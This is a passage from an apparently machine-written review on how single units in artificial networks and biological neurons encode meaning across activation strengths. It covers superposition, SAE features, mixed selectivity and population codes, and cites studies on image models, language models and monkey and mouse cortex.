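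The two accounts also define polysemanticity differently. In 2023, a unit counted as having one meaning only if all its labels were related. In the thesis, a unit is polysemantic if the label for at least one of its ranges mixes unrelated concepts. A unit with only windmills in one range and only closets in another would therefore count as having a single meaning under the thesis definition, even though it is a clear example of the range view. As a result, we can't tell how many of the 85 percent separate unrelated concepts by strength and how many mix them within one range.

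Finally, someone has to decide which concepts are related. La Rosa and colleagues warn in a footnote that this judgment is subjective and that the figures are only an indication. A judge who noticed the vertical rails would classify that unit differently from one who read only the formula.

### Labels without a fixed vocabulary

If missing words make related pictures look unrelated, a larger vocabulary should help. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human annotations with a model that can mark any concept a user lists. They kept the five activation ranges and compared the new labels for ResNet18 with those based on human annotations. From the lowest range to the highest, the two sets shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 percent of their labels.

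The agreement in the lowest range means little, because both versions mostly return default labels there. In the highest range, many of the disagreements are about names. One unit's label was "CD player" in one version and "video player" in the other, probably for the same kind of object. Another unit seemed to respond to shop windows, a concept missing from both vocabularies, so both versions returned related labels such as trade names. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula changed and the overlap improved. The specific labels of the highest ranges are thus less reliable than they look, and some apparent jumps from one subject to another may be artifacts of the vocabulary.

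They also studied a network trained to tell bird species apart. A vocabulary of everyday objects matched the lower ranges reasonably well, because these correspond to general concepts such as water and sky. It failed in the higher ranges, where the units respond to particular species and colours. The shift from general to specific concepts therefore isn't limited to the scene network, although interpolation could contribute to it here too.

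### Single units studied from weak to strong

A few researchers have sorted images by hand without knowing how strongly each one activated the unit being studied. In *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Cammarata did this with more than 800 images for 3b:379, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at one orientation. The images were sampled evenly across the unit's activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves. Weaker ones came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly tilted or interrupted by an angle. Most images with activations near zero contained straight lines or no arc.

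Photographs differ in many ways at once, so the experimenters also drew their own shapes. When they gradually rounded an angle into a curve, the unit's peak activation increased at each step. This is better evidence for the degree view than any of the formulas, because they changed the supposed theme directly and the activation changed with it.

As with the nerve cell tuned to vertical edges, different pictures can produce the same moderate activation, such as a flat curve at the preferred orientation and a perfect curve at a slightly wrong one. Very small changes in angle or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

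The weak activations could also carry a second meaning. The unit is active in only 11 percent of cases, and stronger activations are exponentially rarer than weaker ones. To estimate how much each strength matters, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the unit's total activity. They attribute the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and they found faint curves in many of the pictures that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. They conclude that any secondary function must be rare. That seems plausible, but 45 percent is a large share to attribute to noise and labelling errors.

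*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to more abstract themes. The researchers studied channels in the last convolutional layer of the image network in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One unit responds to Donald Trump. They sorted about 650 images and found that more than 90 percent of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The unit responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. They describe a landscape of associations with Trump as the tallest peak. The strength of the response matches their intuitions about how closely people are associated with him, but they had no independent measure of association to compare it with.

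A theme of this kind can be stretched to cover more cases than a curve can. Another unit responds most strongly to words about mental illness and its treatment, and weakly or moderately to ordinary negative emotions such as sadness. Sadness could be a milder case of the same theme or a separate concept with its own range, and the activations alone don't settle which. The degree view could become impossible to refute if any association counts as a lesser degree. To avoid this, researchers would have to state the theme first and then use it to predict how new examples will rank by activation, as they effectively did in the experiment with rounded angles.

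Some CLIP units are polysemantic even by a generous standard. Goh and colleagues checked 50 units and classed 76 percent as interpretable, 18 percent as polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6 percent as uninterpretable. The subjects of a polysemantic unit were often only superficially linked, as in a unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Links like these don't make one subject a weaker case of another.

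The most difficult case for both views is a unit that responds to East Africa. Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images and found that its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to come mostly from people's ethnicity. They call this a "distinct regime change" and say it was the first they had seen in a unit they studied closely. As the range view predicts, the unit responds to different kinds of thing at different strengths. But flags and faces are both connected with the same region, and Goh and colleagues suggest that the unit's activation may reflect how strongly a picture indicates that region. Flags are rarer than faces but are nearly conclusive evidence of the region, whereas faces are only weak evidence.

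On that explanation, the activation still measures degree, but the degree of evidence for a region rather than the amount of any visible feature. If so, several weak clues in the same picture should add up, which an experimenter could test. A crowd, a landscape and a few words on a sign might together produce the same activation as a flag.

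## The view that a neuron adds up overlapping features

The East Africa unit may add up weak clues that all relate to one region. On the superposition view, a unit also adds up unrelated features. Any activation ranges with different meanings are a by-product of how heavily the unit weights each feature and how often and how strongly the features occur.

### From features to a single activation

Suppose a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by its strength f, as in the SAE formula, except that the features now belong to the network itself. An MLP neuron that reads this layer has its own list of weights, v. Writing v·d for the sum of the entries of v and d multiplied in pairs, the neuron's total before the nonlinearity is

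z = (v·d₁)f₁ + (v·d₂)f₂ + … + b

Each feature has an effective weight on the neuron, v·d, which is large when the neuron's weights v match the feature's pattern d. The same formula works for a residual-stream coordinate, where the effective weight is the feature's entry at that coordinate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a sum of this kind into the signal from the feature of interest and the "cross-talk" from all the others.

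A neuron could have no bias and effective weights of 1.0 for feature A and 0.4 for feature B, where each feature's strength is between 0 and 1.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A weak A can produce the same activation of 0.4 as a full-strength B, so even an exact measurement of this neuron cannot distinguish them. A second neuron with weights of 0 for A and 1.0 for B could, because it would be silent for the weak A and active for B. The range view would describe the first neuron correctly if both features were always either absent or at full strength, because its activations would then fall into neat clusters.

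Now suppose that A and B are equally common, never occur together, and take every strength from 0 to 1 equally often. The neuron's activations range from 0 to 1 for A, but stay below 0.4 for B. Every activation above 0.4 therefore comes from A. Below 0.4, about 71 percent come from B and the rest from weak cases of A. Strong activations have one meaning and weak ones are mixed, even though no range is reserved for either feature.

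Real neurons receive contributions from far more than two features. When a text is about sports, the sports feature adds to the neuron's activation, and everything else in the text adds or subtracts a little more. Sums of many small, unrelated contributions tend towards a bell curve, so the distribution of activations across texts about one concept should be roughly bell-shaped, with a mean that depends on the concept and a width that depends on the other features. If those other features contribute a standard deviation of 0.5, full-strength A and full-strength B have a separation (d′) of only 1.2.

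The superposition view therefore predicts the same overlapping humps that Haider and colleagues found in GPT-2 and took as support for ranges.

### How rarity keeps features apart

If A and B each occur independently on one input in a hundred, they occur together on one in ten thousand, so the confusing total of 1.4 is rare. This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

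Shi and colleagues consider the smallest possible case, in which two on-or-off features share one unit with weights of 1 and −1. One ReLU recovers the first feature from positive values, and another recovers the second from negative values. This method fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero. If each feature has probability p, the method leaves p/(1 − p) of its variance unexplained, or about 1 percent when p is 0.01. A purely linear method leaves half of the variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

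Sparsity doesn't help distinguish a weak A from a full-strength B when both produce the same activation, because only one feature is present in either case. It also helps less as more features share the neuron. If 50 other features share it and each occurs on 1 percent of inputs, at least one of them accompanies A about 39 percent of the time. If each occurs on 0.1 percent of inputs, this falls to about 5 percent. You would therefore expect activations to form separate clusters in a neuron shared by a few rare features, and to blur together in one shared by many common features.

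Some overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions. Two directions of length one have an overlap of 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the mean squared overlap of n features in m dimensions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 10,000 features in the 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream, this gives a typical overlap of at least 0.035. With that much overlap, one feature hardly disturbs another, but a text can activate hundreds of features at once.

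### Networks that learn to share neurons

Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to inspect completely and showed that training can produce superposition in them. Their basic network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each artificial feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Some features counted more than others toward the network's score.

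A network with five features and two hidden numbers stored more features as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, it stored only the two most important. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden numbers.

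Storing another feature lets the network recover more of its input, but overlap with the other features adds errors. The ReLU removes some of these errors by replacing negative ones with zero. Features stored in opposite directions therefore cause no error when only one feature is active.

To study actual neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer too. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, a few neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did.

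In between, many neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with small weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that nearly all the largest activations of such a neuron would come from its primary feature, while its lower activations would be much more mixed. They see a resemblance to language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower ones. Such a neuron is like the earlier one with features A and B, but with several secondary features in place of B. A strong activation identifies A, but no secondary feature has its own range of activation strengths.

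A neuron's activation strength can also give no information about which feature is present. In a network with ten features and five neurons, when the features were very rare, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron takes part in four features, and you have to see which other neuron is active to know which of the four is present.

One arrangement in the absolute-value network comes closer to the range view. A neuron has input weights of 2 for one feature and −½ for another, and output weights of ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but an incorrect 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only 0.25 to the first.

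The neuron's strong activations therefore must not affect the second output. Another neuron prevents this by suppressing that output whenever the first feature would interfere. So unrelated features can activate a neuron at different strengths in a trained network, and the network can process them differently, but in this case doing so takes two neurons.

These experiments show what training can do when features are sparse and independent. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, whose features nobody knows in advance.

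### Sharing by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Because training starts from random weights, one neuron may by chance be the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens both connections. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and say it could occur in the same network as superposition.

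With n features and m neurons, the chance that two given features start out on the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared starts is about n²/2m. In the simplest model, two features on one neuron both stay if their weights have opposite signs, but if the signs match, they interfere and only one stays. That leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, and experiments with 256 features matched this formula well. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 such neurons in a layer of 256, and still about four in a layer of 4,096.

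That model's training examples never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not hurt its performance. If dogs and aeroplanes had often appeared together, training would have favoured separating them. Unrelated features tend to coincide rarely in practice, but it is an open question how often they would have to coincide for this accidental sharing to disappear.

The two accounts make different predictions about activation ranges. In a crowded network, primary features should dominate the strong activations and a mixture of secondary ones should fill the weak activations. In the accidental model, nearly all final weights were close to 0, 1 or −1, so two features on one neuron differed in sign but not in size, and neither was the weak one. Adding neurons should relieve crowding but would only make accidental sharing less common. Retraining from different random weights should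 change which features share a neuron by accident.

Haider and colleagues cite both causes without choosing between them, since their method works on the activations whichever cause produced them. But neither cause explains why networks in general would keep unrelated concepts in separate activation ranges.

A residual-stream coordinate can be polysemantic even when no features overlap. Shi and colleagues start with two features on two separate coordinates and rotate the directions by 45 degrees. Each coordinate then responds to both features, with weights of magnitude about 0.71. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features. At a coordinate where both weights are positive, the two features have exactly the same range.

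### SAE features at weak and strong activations

If neurons are hard to read because they add up features, the obvious remedy is to recover the features with an SAE and study those instead. This also allows a test, because an SAE feature that stands for a single thing should do so whether it is weakly or strongly active.

Bricken and colleagues made an early attempt at this test in 2023. They chose features that matched recognizable sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and calculated how likely those tokens were at each activation level. The features were less specific at weak activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model whose features are too abstract to match to a list of tokens.

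Templeton and colleagues studied four features, picked for being easy to describe. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare the text at about 1,000 activations of each feature with the feature's description. The model scored the text from 0, for no connection to the description, to 3, for a clean match. The text was always highly consistent with the description at strong activations, but scores were lower at weak ones.

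The Golden Gate Bridge feature was most active on references to the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels. It was weakly active on other text, including instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. The activation could reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is, both of which fit the degree view. It could also include interference from overlapping features, as the superposition view predicts. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the researchers may have described them slightly wrong. The landmarks look like a matter of degree, while the through-holes could be either distantly related to tunnels or a result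 of interference. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much. They found that setting them to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. La Rosa and colleagues found something similar in image networks, where activations near zero received default labels.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features of SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2, without using written descriptions. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength. A judge saw four texts from one group and a fifth that didn't activate the feature, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guesses would be right 20 percent of the time. Human judges were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent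 of the time on the strongest groups. Results were clearly above chance even for the weakest groups, so weak activations aren't just noise.

They then changed the test so that all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different strength group than the other four. If a feature marked only the presence of one concept, the judge should do no better than chance. If it marked the concept's degree, the judge should do better when the groups are further apart in strength, and should find a strong text among weak ones about as easily as a weak text among strong ones.

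Neither pattern appeared. When a text from the weakest group was placed among texts from the strongest, the judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, found it 51 percent of the time. When most of the texts were weak, the judge almost never beat chance, and it found a strong text among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning. They also found no clear evidence of features that purely measure degree, though some probably exist.

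The lopsided result fits a feature whose strong texts share a clear theme and whose weak texts are a mixture. A weak text stands out among strong texts that share a theme. Among weak texts with little in common, a strong text may look like the clearest example of the feature, leading the judge to pick a different text. Primary and secondary features should produce this pattern, but the result comes from one judge model and SAEs for one small language model.

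### How much cleaner SAE features are than neurons

Templeton and colleagues also took a random sample of features from an SAE with about a million features and measured the correlation between each feature's activation and that of every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the sampled features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE's features were not just copies of single neurons.

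They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one and used the description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, which also scored higher on the 0-to-3 scale. In a manual check of 50 of each, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. These results suggest that features are much easier to interpret than neurons.

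However, an SAE whose features are easy to describe hasn't necessarily found the features that the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features from SAEs that were partly frozen at random values during training scored nearly as well on automated interpretability as those from fully trained SAEs. Even when the frozen part was the one that decides when each feature is active, about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 out of 1.

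### The most dominant features

An average over all features can also hide problems in the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's features by dominance, a feature's average share of the SAE's total activation. Dominance is very uneven. The SAEs had dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, yet in the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on an input.

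In their test, a language model writes a description of a feature, and a judge uses it to rank three texts by activation strength, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activations. Random guessing would get the whole order right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 percent, and the rest scored 64.1 percent. Dominant features did worse in 65.2 percent of the SAEs, and the gap was statistically significant for five of the seven SAE designs.

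Dominant features were less cleanly tied to a single concept than the others, though the average gap was small. The gap was larger for some popular designs, at 5.1 points for TopK and 5.9 for BatchTopK. It persisted when Zhang and Wang matched features by how often they were active, gave longer instructions for writing the descriptions, and changed the models that wrote and judged them. In artificial data with known concepts, dominant features were again less likely to stay within a single concept.

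The ranking test can catch mistakes that simpler tests miss. Zhang and Wang made false descriptions of 80 artificial features by swapping what produced high and middle activations. Ranking favored the true description for all 80, while tests that measure only whether a feature is active favored it for at most 22. A researcher who uses an on-or-off test could therefore conclude that a feature has a single meaning without checking whether that meaning changes with activation strength.

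Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, report what looks like the opposite result for SAEs trained on CLIP. The more strongly a feature activated on its top 20 images, the more visually similar those images tended to be (correlation 0.75), so features with higher peaks were easier to interpret. But a feature can activate very strongly on a few images and still contribute little overall, so a high peak doesn't show that a feature is dominant. They also looked only at the strongest images, where meanings should be clearest anyway if the superposition view is right.

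Zhang and Wang found another problem, which they call sharding. An SAE can split one direction among several features that are active in different contexts. In an SAE trained on the language model Pythia-160M, one feature responded to definite articles and another to possessives. They were rarely active together, yet adding either feature's pattern changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way (a similarity of 0.94, where 1 is identical). If an SAE has split a concept this way, one feature's activation doesn't measure how strongly the whole concept is present.

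Better training may not remove these faults completely. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), SAE features become polysemantic when the underlying features often occur together, because an SAE has to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features at a time. This can happen even when the underlying features are uncorrelated. Two features that each occur independently on half of all inputs still occur together on a quarter of them, and an SAE can use fewer features at a time by combining them.

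Changing the units therefore makes the strongest activations much easier to name, but doesn't settle what the weaker ones mean. Haider and colleagues even applied ranges to SAE features, with some success. Carlson (2025) uses SAEs to analyze economic surveys in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. Carlson instead discards activation strength by default, because researchers don't yet understand it well, and counts a concept as present if its feature is active at all. This avoids interpreting the size of an activation, but gives the weakest and least specific activations the same weight as the strongest.

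## The view from neuroscience that meaning is read from populations

Researchers train SAEs hoping to find units that each make sense on their own. According to the population view, which comes mainly from neuroscience, single units don't have to make sense, because the rest of the brain or network uses the combined activity of many units.

One argument for this view is that nerve cells are noisy. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes per second on average for one stimulus and 30 for another. In a fifth of a second, it fires about 4 spikes for the first and 6 for the second. Spike counts typically vary by roughly the square root of their average, so the two averages are only about 0.9 standard deviations apart (d′). Averaging 100 such cells would raise this separation to about 9 if their noise were independent, but neighbouring cells tend to fluctuate together. Jun, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in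 *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex*, found median correlations of 0.15 to 0.19 between pairs of cells in monkeys that saw a single stimulus. If every pair had a correlation of 0.15, averaging 100 cells would raise the separation only to about 2.2.

Averaging works for cells that respond alike. The stronger argument for the population view is that cells that respond differently can together support decisions that none could support alone.

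### A decision that needs a nonlinear cell

Suppose a monkey sees cue A or cue B during a recognition or recall memory task. It has to press a lever for cue A in the recognition task and for cue B in the recall task. Two of its cells have mixed selectivity for the cue and the task. The table gives their average rates in spikes per second.

| | Linear cell, recognition | Linear cell, recall | Nonlinear cell, recognition | Nonlinear cell, recall |
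|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Cue B | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

In the linear cell, cue B always adds 20 spikes per second and recall always adds 10. The nonlinear cell fires more only when cue B and recall coincide.

A linear readout is a later cell that adds up its inputs with fixed weights and responds if the total passes a threshold, much as a linear probe does in an artificial network. A readout that receives input only from the linear cell can detect cue B with a threshold of 25. But it can't signal when the monkey should press the lever, because it would have to respond to rates of 10 and 40 but not to 20 and 30.

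Adding more linear cells would not help. In any linear cell, the rates for the two "press" conditions have the same sum as the rates for the other two (here, 10 + 40 = 20 + 30), and the same is true for any weighted sum of linear cells. If both "press" conditions were above the threshold and the other two below it, the "press" total would have to be larger.

One nonlinear cell solves the problem. If the readout doubles the nonlinear cell's rate and subtracts the linear cell's, it gets 10 for cue A in recognition and 20 for cue B in recall. The other two conditions give 0 and −10, so a threshold of 5 produces the right decision in all four conditions.

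Neither cell has a separate range of rates for each variable. Every trial has both a cue and a task, so every rate reflects both. In the linear cell, a rate of 20 indicates cue A together with recall, and successively higher rates alternate between the two tasks. In the nonlinear cell, a rate of 10 is consistent with three of the four conditions. Finding mixed selectivity in a cell is therefore not evidence for the range view.

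### Recordings from the prefrontal cortex

*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues with coining the term "mixed selectivity". In 2013, they analysed recordings of 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different pictures from a set of four and had to remember them in order. In the recognition task, it then saw a second sequence and had to release a bar if this matched the first. In the recall task, it was shown three pictures and had to look at the two it had seen before, in their original order. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first pictures, three possible second pictures and two tasks.

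Many cells responded to combinations of these variables. One fired mostly for two of the pictures when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first picture.

Rigotti and colleagues then added noise to each cell's data so that its average rate was the same in both tasks. This removed the signal that a conventional analysis would look for but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A linear readout of the whole population could still identify the task. Its accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial, as the monkey had more to remember. A cell can therefore help the population represent a concept even when its average rates make it look irrelevant to that concept.

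They also measured the population's dimensionality. Each condition can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are each cell's average firing rate, and the dimensionality is the number of axes needed to locate all the points. In the lever example, linear cells can spread the four conditions over a plane at most, and the nonlinear cell moves one condition off that plane.

Noise moves the points around, which makes the axes hard to count directly. Rigotti and colleagues counted decisions instead. With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to assign a yes or no to each one. If a linear readout can learn N of them, the estimated dimensionality is

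d = log₂ N

To estimate how many dimensions a larger population would have, they created extra cells by swapping the picture labels in the real cells' data. With enough cells, the estimate reached the maximum of 24. Simulated cells that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, enough for fewer than 256 of the 17 million decisions.

In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, Rigotti and colleagues found that the dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes. They used 121 cells that had been recorded during enough error trials to analyse. A readout could identify both pictures as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not forgotten what they saw. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each cell's response, but not when they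 subtracted the linear part.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to turn left or right depending on a combination of two cues. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 percent less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones. Both results are correlations. Distraction, for example, might cause both the mistakes and the disrupted nonlinear responses.

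### What mixing gains and what it costs

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixing variables within cells lets a simple readout produce a huge number of different responses. With highly specialized cells, the same readout can't produce some responses that depend on more than one variable. An animal with mixed cells could learn a new rule by changing only the readout's weights, without developing new cells.

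But nonlinear mixing can make it harder to apply what one has learned to new situations. Suppose the monkey learns to tell cue A from cue B only in the recognition task. The linear cell fires 20 more spikes per second for cue B in both the recognition and recall tasks. The nonlinear cell fires at the same rate for both cues in recognition, so a readout trained on that task can't learn how the cell distinguishes them in recall. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) associates high dimensionality with flexibility and memory capacity, and low dimensionality with generalizing to new situations.

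A population can, to some degree, both generalize across contexts and keep combinations of variables distinguishable. Strong additive effects can make a distinction look similar in every context, while weaker nonlinear effects keep the combinations distinguishable. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre frontal cortex* (Walters, 2020) summarizes evidence that both areas represent task variables in an abstract format that helps with generalization. In the number-comparison task of *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, the monkeys' prefrontal cells first carried a rich mixture of information about the numbers and their order, then settled into a simpler code for "same" or "different". This code also worked for pairs of numbers that the readout had not been trained on.

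Barrett and Miller (2026) emphasize low-dimensional codes. They describe the brain as compressing sensory signals into lower-dimensional ones, with some loss of detail, and attribute much of this compression to the cortex. This may not contradict the case for high dimensionality, because neuroscientists define dimensionality in several ways, as an essay in The Transmitter points out. For example, a bent wire takes up three dimensions of space, but a single number can specify any position along it.

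### Few categories in the mouse cortex

Rigotti and colleagues studied one area known for complicated cells. Posani and colleagues, who include Fusi, looked at 43 regions of the mouse cortex, using the International Brain Laboratory's public recordings of about 14,000 cells. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and received water if they succeeded.

Even when cells have mixed selectivity, a region can still contain distinct groups, or categories, of cells that respond similarly. For example, one group could combine the image's position with the mouse's choice, and another could combine whisker movements with reward. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, by Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, distinguishes mixed cells that form such categories from mixed cells that don't.

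Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly each cell responded to eight variables, such as the side of the image, its contrast, the choice and the reward, then used k-means to group cells with similar profiles. K-means always returns groups, as it did for La Rosa and colleagues, so Posani and colleagues also ran it on artificial cells drawn from a single smooth distribution with the same average and spread as the real cells. They counted a region as categorical only if the groups of real cells were significantly more distinct than the artificial ones.

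Only three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Even in the visual cortex, some apparent groups also occurred in the artificial data. Grouping weakened from sensory regions to cognitive ones (correlation −0.63), while dimensionality increased.

They also tested how many decisions a linear readout could learn. They randomly divided the conditions that a region could distinguish into two equal groups and trained a readout to tell the groups apart. In almost every region, the readout could learn more than 90 percent of these divisions. The regions differed more in how many conditions they could distinguish, which ranged from 5 to all 16.

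The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under a slightly different title. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute describes specialized cells as exceptions in its announcement, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. It adds that most cells encode several variables, but that any of these is difficult to decode from one cell alone.

The test for categories doesn't establish that last point, which is the population view. The test compares the profiles of different cells and doesn't measure how much one cell's rates overlap between conditions, so a region with no categories could still contain some cells whose rates distinguish two stimuli very well. The eight variables also explained only about 16 percent of the variation in a typical cell's activity, so the test could have missed groups based on other variables.

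Another experiment gives more direct evidence about what the brain uses. Some cells in the visual cortex of mice are much better than others at identifying a stimulus, but later areas give these cells no extra weight, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. If the brain reads even these cells as part of a population, we can infer little from a cell's label about how the brain uses it.

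### Evidence for specialized cells

The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, which covered the 2024 preprint, also presents the case for specialized neurons. Supporters point to cells in the visual cortex that respond to movement in one direction, and to a 2019 study, supported by work from 2021, that found groups of prefrontal cells in rats tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, a senior researcher on the mouse study, replies that experimenters who lower a single electrode into the brain can easily miss the quieter, less selective cells nearby.

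*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys responded only to number, only to the order of the numbers, or only to the decision, while others responded to a mix of these. The two types need not be separate populations. If the strength of each variable's influence varies smoothly from cell to cell, a few cells will depend almost entirely on one variable by chance.

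Concept cells are the most striking example of specialized neurons. Researchers have recorded them in the medial temporal lobes of people with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. A concept cell may respond to photographs of one famous person and to that person's written name, but to hardly anything else in the experiment. *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* offers a theoretical model in which cells can become this selective if they have enough inputs, about 100 in an earlier layer and about 10,000 in the layer with the concept cells.

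Concept cells are evidence against a strong version of the population view, on which no single cell is informative. But an experiment can show a patient only a small sample of the things they know. Suppose a cell responds to 50 of the 10,000 people and objects a patient would recognize. If the patient sees 100 of them at random, the cell will respond to one or none about 91 percent of the time. If it responds to one, it will seem specific to that one even though it also responds to 49 others.

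The range of stimuli tested also matters for face cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects. Experimenters have mostly studied them with pictures of faces. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues showed monkeys hundreds of objects and found graded responses to those as well. A cell's responses to objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and revealed things about its tuning that its responses to faces did not. The weaker responses therefore carried information, but they seemed to reflect the same tuning as the strong ones rather than a separate meaning.

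Tasks with few variables can also make cells look more specialized than they are. *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing* reports on a simulated network that learned to predict stimuli. As the stimuli became more complex, the share of mixed cells doubled and cells that signalled only prediction errors became rarer. Fusi allows that the bias might sometimes be in the opposite direction, and that cells could respond differently in emotional situations outside the laboratory.

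### Cells that switch between two stimuli

In all these accounts, a cell is assumed to combine its inputs at any given moment. Jennifer Groh and her collaborators have proposed that a cell can also respond to one stimulus for a while and then to another. This could help the brain distinguish between two objects that activate many of the same cells.

Suppose a cell averages 5 spikes for stimulus A, 20 for stimulus B, and 12.5 when both are present. It might produce 12 or 13 spikes on a typical trial, or about 5 on half the trials and about 20 on the other half. Both patterns give the same average, so researchers have to look at the distribution of counts to tell them apart.

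Jun and colleagues, including Groh, did this with recordings from the visual cortex of six monkeys. They showed two striped patterns separately and together, and counted spikes in the first 200 milliseconds. In one set of experiments, the patterns were side by side and looked like two objects. In the other, they were superimposed and looked like a single plaid. For each cell and pair of patterns, a statistical comparison asked which of four descriptions best fitted the responses to both patterns together:

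- **Single:** the cell responds as if only one pattern were there, and it is the same one every time.
- **Outside:** its average is above or below its averages for both patterns alone.
- **Intermediate:** it has one typical count, somewhere between the two averages.
- **Mixture:** it responds as if to A on some trials and as if to B on others.

Jun and colleagues focused on cases in which the best description was at least twice as likely as the next best. In the primary visual cortex, 33 percent of these were mixtures when the patterns were side by side, but only 2 percent when they were superimposed. In earlier recordings, reanalysed in a similar way, mixtures made up 38 percent of cases in an area that responds to faces and 67 percent in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain area that processes sound.

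If all the cells switched to A together, the brain would temporarily lose B. Jun and colleagues tested for this by comparing pairs of cells recorded at the same time. Among cells with the clearest switching, the activity of those that preferred the same pattern tended to rise and fall together (median correlation 0.49), while the activity of those that preferred different patterns tended slightly to move in opposite directions (−0.14). This suggests that some cells respond to A while others respond to B, so the population keeps both.

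The comparison between one and two objects is imperfect because the conditions also differed in other ways. The superimposed patterns were larger, and the monkeys only kept their eyes still while viewing them. When viewing the side-by-side patterns during the primary visual cortex recordings, they also performed a task with a third pattern elsewhere on the screen. The counts also can't detect a cell that switches several times within 200 milliseconds, because its count would be intermediate.

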